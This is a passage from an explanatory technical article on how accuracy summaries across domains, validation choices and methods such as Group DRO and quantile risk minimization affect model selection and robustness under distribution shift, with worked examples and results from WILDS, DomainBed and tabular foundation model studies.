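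Much larger differences in the accuracy of the worst tenth of devices are possible with the same mean and standard deviation as FedLF. The worst tenth would average 26.6% if a tenth of devices had an accuracy of 26.6% and the rest 69.9%, but 60.7% if an eighth had 100% and the rest 60.7%. Reporting the worst tenth separates these cases, but a method's ranking on it can still depend on the experiment. In the paper that introduced CRAFT, its worst tenth on CIFAR-10 was more than three times as accurate as FedLF's. Irshaid and colleagues used a different network and found CRAFT behind FedLF on this measure in four of their six CIFAR-10 settings.

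A high mean and a small standard deviation together rule out a severe failure in the tested domains if there are few of them. The lowest accuracy among D domains can't be more than √(D − 1) standard deviations below the mean. With a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 2 points, the lowest accuracy among ten domains is at least 84%, but among 100 domains it could be as low as about 70%.

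## What does each summary reward when it is used to choose a model?

Developers usually train many versions of a model, score each one on a validation set and keep the highest-scoring one. They use this process, called model selection, to choose hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and decide when to stop training. When the score is a summary of accuracy across domains, the choice of summary determines which weaknesses remain in the model that people use. Group DRO targets the worst group during training itself, but it beat standard training on only one of the ten WILDS datasets.

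### Five models, five winners

Suppose a developer tests five models on 20 domains. One large domain has 43% of the test examples, and each of the other 19 has 3%. The models have these accuracies:

| Model | Large domain | Eighteen small domains | Last small domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 80% | 40% |
| B | 82% | 86% | 50% |
| C | 87% | 87% | 10% |
| D | 78% | 74% | 74% |
| E | 60% | 60% | 60% |

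Each summary puts a different model first:

| Model | Pooled accuracy | Domain average | Tenth percentile | Worst domain | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **85.3%** | 78.8% | 80% | 40% | 9.5 points |
| B | 83.2% | **84.0%** | 82% | 50% | 7.8 points |
| C | 84.7% | 83.2% | **87%** | 10% | 16.8 points |
| D | 75.7% | 74.2% | 74% | **74%** | 0.9 points |
| E | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60% | 60% | **0 points** |

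Selecting by pooled accuracy rewards accuracy in the domains with the most test examples. One more percentage point in the large domain raises pooled accuracy as much as 14 more points in a small one. Model A therefore has the higher pooled accuracy and is selected, although model B is more accurate in all 19 small domains.

The domain average rewards gains across many domains. Model B scores six points higher than A in each of eighteen small domains and ten points higher in the last small one, which outweighs its 13-point loss in the large domain.

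The tenth percentile rewards high accuracy in every domain except the worst. With 20 domains, it is the second-lowest accuracy under the nearest-rank rule, so model C ranks first even though it fails on 90% of the examples in one domain.

Worst-domain accuracy rewards a model for doing well in its worst domain, however much accuracy it loses elsewhere. On 10,000 test examples, model D gets 102 more right than model A in A's worst domain but 1,055 fewer right in the others. A developer might accept that if A's worst domain is a hospital whose patients have nowhere else to go, but probably not if it is one of many cameras in a forest.

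Selecting by lowest variance rewards similar accuracy across domains, whether that accuracy is high or low. Model D is at least 14 points more accurate than model E in every domain, yet E has the lower variance. The other four summaries always rank a model higher if it is more accurate in every domain.

A developer can also set a minimum accuracy for every domain and then choose the model with the highest domain average among those that meet it. With a minimum of 50%, this method selects model B, and with a minimum of 60%, it selects model D.

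### Validation data from old or new domains

The result of model selection also depends on which domains supply the validation data. For their standard models, Koh and colleagues compared hyperparameters chosen on held-back data from the training domains with hyperparameters chosen on other domains, such as 32 cameras that appear in neither the training set nor the test set. The table gives results on the OOD test sets, with standard deviations in brackets:

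| Dataset | Metric | Chosen on training domains | Chosen on new domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Macro F1 | 29.8 (0.6) | 31.0 (1.3) |
| Camelyon17 | Average accuracy | 65.8% (4.9) | 70.3% (6.4) |
| FMoW | Worst-region accuracy | 31.9% (0.8) | 32.8% (0.5) |
| PovertyMap | Lower of urban and rural correlations | 0.46 (0.06) | 0.46 (0.07) |
| Amazon | Tenth-percentile accuracy | 53.8% (0.8) | 53.8% (0.8) |
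| Py150 | Accuracy on class and method names | 67.9% (0.1) | 67.9% (0.1) |

Validation on new domains was never worse, but three of the six results are ties, and the other three gaps are all smaller than two standard errors. The largest gap, on the tissue patches, is 4.5 points with a standard error of 2.5. On those patches, choosing the model by its accuracy at a new hospital also lowered accuracy at the training hospitals from 98.7% to 93.2%.

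The comparison keeps the validation domains out of training in both cases. A developer who validated on the training domains could also train on the extra domains, which would add a fourth hospital for the tissue patches. Koh and colleagues didn't test whether training on that hospital would help more than using it for validation.

The opposite result comes from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, the paper that introduced DomainBed. They compared nine training methods on seven image datasets, hiding one domain at a time for testing. For each method and test domain they drew 20 random hyperparameter settings, and they repeated the whole study three times, which required 45,900 networks. They then chose among the settings in different ways:

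| Validation data | Score used to choose | ERM, all seven datasets | ERM, colored digits | ERM, other six | Group DRO, all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back examples from the training domains | Pooled accuracy | 67.0% | 52.0% | 69.5% | 65.5% |
| Each training domain in turn, left out of training | Domain average | 63.8% | 34.2% | 68.7% | 61.8% |
| Held-back examples from the test domain | Accuracy in that domain | 68.9% | 58.5% | 70.7% | 68.4% |

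For ERM, validation on the training domains beat validation on left-out domains by 3.2 points, but most of this gap comes from the colored digits. Without them, the gap is 0.8 points, though validation on the training domains still did better on five of the six remaining datasets and tied on the other.

The colored digits have only three domains. When one is held out for testing and another for validation, the validation model trains on a single domain, while the final model trains on two. The validation score therefore measures a different model from the one the developer will use. In WILDS, the validation and test scores come from the same model. Koh and colleagues also point out that their datasets tend to have many more domains than those in DomainBed, which have a few that can differ a great deal, such as cartoons and photos. A good score on 32 randomly drawn validation cameras is better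 evidence of accuracy on other cameras than a good score on cartoons is of accuracy on photos.

Choosing settings differently for two training methods can also make one look better than it is. When both are tuned with labels from the test domain, IRM averages 69.2% and ERM 68.9%. If a researcher instead compared that IRM result with ERM tuned on the training domains, IRM would look 2.2 points better instead of 0.3. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a training method for new domains is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

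### Choosing with few group labels, or none

Selecting a model by worst-group accuracy requires knowing the group of every validation example. Idrissi and colleagues (2022) compared methods that train with and without group labels, and found that balancing the classes or groups worked about as well as more complex methods. Mussard and colleagues explain that this benchmark used group labels on the validation set for every method. A method that trains without group labels may therefore still have needed them to reach its published accuracy.

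Yang and colleagues found that developers without group labels can do surprisingly well by selecting the model with the highest worst-class accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy for any true label. They can calculate it from any labeled validation set.

It isn't obvious why this works, because accuracy on a class can be high even when accuracy on a small group within it is low. In the celebrity photos, men make up only 5.8% of the blond class (1,749 of 29,983 photos), so a 40-point drop in accuracy on blond men would lower accuracy on the class by only 2.3 points. Worst-class accuracy can still be a useful guide if models that misclassify blond men also tend to misclassify blond women. That is plausible here, since only 15% of the photos show blond hair and a model that favors the common class will misclassify both. But worst-class accuracy can't distinguish between two models that are equally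 accurate on blond hair overall and differ only in their accuracy on blond men and blond women.

Even with group labels, worst-group accuracy can be a poor score for selection when there are many groups. Mussard and colleagues used a search program that tries one configuration of settings and uses its score to choose the next, for 15 tries. In their texture dataset, each combination of class and style has at most 24 validation images, so worst-group accuracy moves in steps of about four percentage points or more. With 64 groups, it is often close to zero. If most configurations score zero, the program has no basis for choosing the next one.

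In all the texture tests with 16 or more groups, choosing models by their mean accuracy on the worst three groups gave higher worst-group accuracy on the test set than choosing them by worst-group accuracy. With 64 groups, choosing by plain accuracy was also slightly better than choosing by worst-group accuracy. Each result covers 50 runs, though the experiments used only one training method, which balances the groups, and textures are among the hardest of the datasets. The results show that a measure can be so noisy that choosing models by a different measure improves it more, but they don't show that three is the right number of groups to average.

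### The winner's score is partly luck

The highest of many validation scores usually overstates how well the chosen model will do when someone tests it again. Suppose a developer compares 20 models at ten hospitals, with 50 validation patients at each. All 20 models are in truth equally good, with an accuracy of 60% at one hospital and 90% at the others. The standard error at the bad hospital is 6.9 points, and the highest of 20 independent normal draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best worst-hospital score will therefore be about

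60% + 1.87 × 6.9 ≈ 73%

The developer would pick that model and report 73%, but its accuracy on new patients at the same hospital would be 60%. Choosing by pooled accuracy would also inflate the winner's score, but only by about 2.7 points, because pooled accuracy uses all 500 patients and so has a standard error of 1.4 points.

This calculation assumes that the models make independent errors. In practice they are tested on the same validation patients and make many of the same mistakes, so the inflation is smaller.

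A minimum across hospitals is biased downward, which can offset the inflation from choosing the highest-scoring model. If all 20 models have a true accuracy of 80% at all ten hospitals, a typical worst-hospital score is about 71%, and the best of the 20 is about 77%. On new samples of the same size, the winner would fall back to about 71%. Its validation score therefore overestimates its next worst-hospital score by about six points, but underestimates its true worst-hospital accuracy by about three. A developer can't tell from the score alone whether it is above or below the model's true worst-hospital accuracy.

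Stopping training when validation accuracy peaks is also a form of selection, so it somewhat inflates the validation accuracy on the tissue patches. Accuracy also varied less between runs at the validation hospital than at the test hospital, and Koh and colleagues attribute part of that difference to the stopping rule.

To report a fair figure, a developer needs data that they didn't use to choose the model. New patients from the same ten hospitals are enough for a fair figure for those hospitals. A fair figure for other hospitals requires data from hospitals that the developer didn't use for selection, because the chosen settings may happen to suit the validation hospitals.

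The DomainBed results for models selected with labels from the test domain illustrate the difference. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz selected models on 20% of each domain's images and scored them on the other 80%, so ERM's gain of 1.9 points can't come from using the same images for both. It probably comes from choosing settings that suit the domain. They don't consider this kind of selection a valid way to measure performance in a new domain, and they limited it to 20 looks at the validation data per method, with no early stopping. They repeated every random choice in the study, including the hyperparameter search, to check that a method hadn't won through a lucky search.

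### How Group DRO trains for the worst group

Model selection can only pick from the models that a developer has already trained. Sagawa and colleagues instead made the worst group part of the training objective. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, set out the method before extending it. If θ stands for the model's parameters and L_g(θ) for its average loss in group g, Group DRO solves

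minimize over θ: max_g L_g(θ)

The maximum can jump from one group to another during training, so the method uses an equivalent form with a weight β_g for each group:

minimize over θ: max_β Σ_g β_g · L_g(θ), with β_g ≥ 0 and Σ_g β_g = 1

The two are equal because the highest weighted average puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. In the version with one example per step, training repeats three operations. It draws a group at random and an example from it, and calculates the loss ℓ. It raises the group's weight and rescales all the weights so that they add up to one:

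β_g ← β_g · exp(η_β · ℓ)

Then it adjusts the model, with a larger step if the group has a larger weight:

θ ← θ − η_θ · β_g · ∇ℓ

The step size η_β controls how fast the weights change, and η_θ controls how fast the model changes. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 2.0 and 0.5, and η_β is 0.01. After one update for each group, the weights are 50.4% and 49.6%. After 100 updates for each group with unchanged losses, they are 82% and 18%. As the model improves on the group with the higher loss, that group's loss falls and its weight grows more slowly.

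If a large network eventually fits every training example, all the losses approach zero and the domain weights stop making a difference. Koh and colleagues therefore stop training early when they use Group DRO.

### Group DRO on WILDS

On the toxic comments, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%. It scored below ERM on the other nine WILDS datasets, including four that earlier comparisons left out:

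| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| RxRx1 (cell images) | 29.9% | 23.0% |
| OGB-MolPCBA (molecules) | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| GlobalWheat | 51.2% | 47.9% |
| Py150 (code completion) | 67.9% | 65.9% |

On the satellite images, Group DRO's worst-region accuracy was 1.5 points below ERM's. The standard error of that gap is 0.9 points, so the result is stronger evidence that Group DRO did not help than that it did harm.

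The method suits the toxic comment data because the test groups also appear in the training set. Even there, most of the improvement may come from balancing the data, since reweighting by label alone did about as well. Koh and colleagues attribute the smaller gains of CORAL and IRM to their implementation sampling the rarer groups more often.

Group DRO might have done better in Koh and colleagues' experiments with more tuning, because they chose most hyperparameters with ERM, reused them for the other methods, and left Group DRO's step size at its default. But it also trailed ERM when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave each method its own random search, under all three ways of choosing settings. With validation on the training domains, the average gap was 1.5 points. More than two thirds of that gap comes from DomainNet, where Group DRO scored 33.7% and ERM 41.2%. DomainNet includes doodles and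 infographics as well as photos, and Group DRO may have concentrated on domains that are hard for any model.

### The worst training domain can be the wrong target

Group DRO trains a model to perform well on any mixture of its training domains. A new hospital is usually not such a mixture, and it may have little in common with the training hospital that has the highest loss.

Suppose a tumor detector is trained on slides from three hospitals, and its loss is much higher at one of them because the slides are blurred. Group DRO shifts weight towards the blurred slides. If the next customer has sharp slides with an unusual stain, the model would have learned more about handling it from the other two hospitals, whose stains vary. The extra weight may not help with the blurred slides either, because the model can't recover detail that the scanner didn't record.

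Small domains add to the problem because the WILDS implementation of Group DRO samples each domain equally often during training, whatever its size. A camera with a single photo is sampled as often as a camera with thousands, so the network sees that photo repeatedly. This may partly explain why Group DRO had a lower macro F1 than ERM on new cameras.

The training domains can also be a different kind of group from those used in the final score. On the satellite images, Group DRO trained for the worst year, but the final score was accuracy in the worst region.

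Jo and colleagues tested a related weakness in 2025. Group DRO assumes that each group looks the same in training and in use, which is doubtful for a group with few training examples. They changed only the rarest group in three image datasets and measured worst-group accuracy for Group DRO and for their own extension of it:

| Dataset | Rarest group in training | Rarest group in the shifted test | Group DRO, original | Group DRO, shifted | Extension, original | Extension, shifted |
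|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored digits | Upright | Turned by 90° | 73.1% | 65.9% | 73.6% | 71.8% |
| Water and land birds | Waterfowl | Seabirds | 94.1% | 91.7% | 95.1% | 93.7% |
| Celebrity photos | Blond men without glasses | Blond men with glasses | 89.3% | 59.8% | 90.4% | 72.1% |

The original results for birds use corrected labels, because the dataset wrongly counts three species of land bird as waterbirds.

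The extension keeps the group weights and also trains against a worst case within each group. It shifts the network's internal representation of each training example slightly in the direction that raises the loss, then trains on the shifted version. The shift can be at most ε/√n_g, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group, so the smallest groups get the most protection.

Part of the fall from 89.3% to 59.8% on the celebrity photos may have occurred because glasses make hair color harder to judge or appear more often in harder photos. But the extension was 12.3 points more accurate on the same photos, so at least that much of the loss was avoidable. Its average accuracy was 1.1 points lower than Group DRO's. The result for the colored digits is less certain, because Group DRO's accuracy on them had a standard deviation of 8.2 points over three runs. Jo and colleagues also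 designed these tests to expose the weakness that their method addresses, so the tests provide little evidence of how often that weakness occurs in practice.

### Training for a quantile

Eastwood and colleagues proposed quantile risk minimization, which trains a model to minimize the α-quantile of its loss across domains. With α = 0.9, the loss can be arbitrarily high in a tenth of domains without affecting the objective. Training this way corresponds to selecting a model by its tenth-percentile accuracy, and it could produce a model like C in the earlier example.

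A quantile of a few training losses depends on only one or two domains. Eastwood and colleagues therefore fit a smooth distribution to the training losses first and minimize the quantile of that distribution. If it is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, the quantity to minimize is

m + z_α · s

where z_α is 1.28 for α = 0.9 and 2.33 for α = 0.99. Suppose five training domains have losses of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8. The mean is 0.40 and the standard deviation 0.21, so the 0.9-quantile is 0.67 and the 0.99-quantile is 0.89. The 0.99-quantile is higher than any of the five losses, so the method can allow for a new domain that is worse than all the training domains. Group DRO would use 0.8, the highest loss observed.

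Differentiating the formula gives the weight of domain d in training:

1/D + z_α · (R_d − m) / (D · s)

where D is the number of domains. At α = 0.9, the domain with a loss of 0.8 gets a weight of 0.69, and the domain with a loss of 0.2 gets −0.04. The negative weight means that training would accept a slightly higher loss in the best domain in order to bring the losses closer together. As α approaches 1, the spread matters more and more relative to the mean, and the method behaves increasingly like the variance penalty in V-REx.

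Eastwood and colleagues report that their method does better than other methods on datasets from WILDS and DomainBed, but their averages for the DomainBed images don't show whether the chosen quantile improved.

### Robust training of tabular foundation models

Recent work applies Group DRO to models that others have already trained. TabPFN, a tabular foundation model, is a network pretrained on many synthetic tables. A user gives it the labeled rows of a new table, and it predicts the label of another row by weighting the labeled rows by relevance. The probability of a label is the total weight of the rows that have it.

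Rare groups can suffer because most of the labeled rows come from other groups. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) simulated a table with four groups, two of which each supplied 5% of the labeled rows. For a typical row from a rare group, only 23% of the weight fell on rows from the same group.

The method retrains the part of the network that sets these weights, which has 8,320 parameters, or 0.016% of the model. It doesn't need group labels because it clusters the rows that share a label, then applies Group DRO with each cluster as a group. In the simulation, this raised the weight on a rare row's own group from 23% to 56%. A second version trains for the worst mixture of the predictions that TabPFN makes from different subsets of the labeled rows.

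Kim and colleagues tested both on five public datasets, such as bank marketing and taxi trips, and on predicting income from US census data. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Test | TabPFN | With Group DRO | With the second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five datasets, average | 47.9% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Income, trained and tested in the same state, average of three | 66.8% | 71.1% | 71.2% |
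| Income, tested in a new state, average of three | 64.2% | 68.3% | 71.9% |
| Massachusetts only | 77.0% | 70.9% | 72.8% |
| Trained in Massachusetts, tested in Michigan | 71.9% | 66.4% | 70.5% |

The gain on the five datasets comes from the group DRO objective, not from the extra training. When Kim and colleagues retrained the same 8,320 parameters with ERM, worst-group accuracy averaged 47.3%, slightly below the original model. Group DRO also raised this average by 15 to 22 points for four other tabular models.

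Some of this gain may come from predicting the rarer label more often, since each group combines a label with an attribute such as sex. The main results include accuracy averaged over groups, which rose from 73.8% to 79.3% on the five datasets, but not pooled accuracy. A bank that cares about total errors can't tell from these averages whether the adapted model would make more.

The income results also show that training for the worst group can lower worst-group accuracy, as it did in Massachusetts. Before the adaptation, Massachusetts had the highest worst-group accuracy of the three states, so it had less to gain, and the clusters used for training may not match the groups used in the test. With Group DRO, the state's average over groups also fell, from 83.0% to 80.0%.
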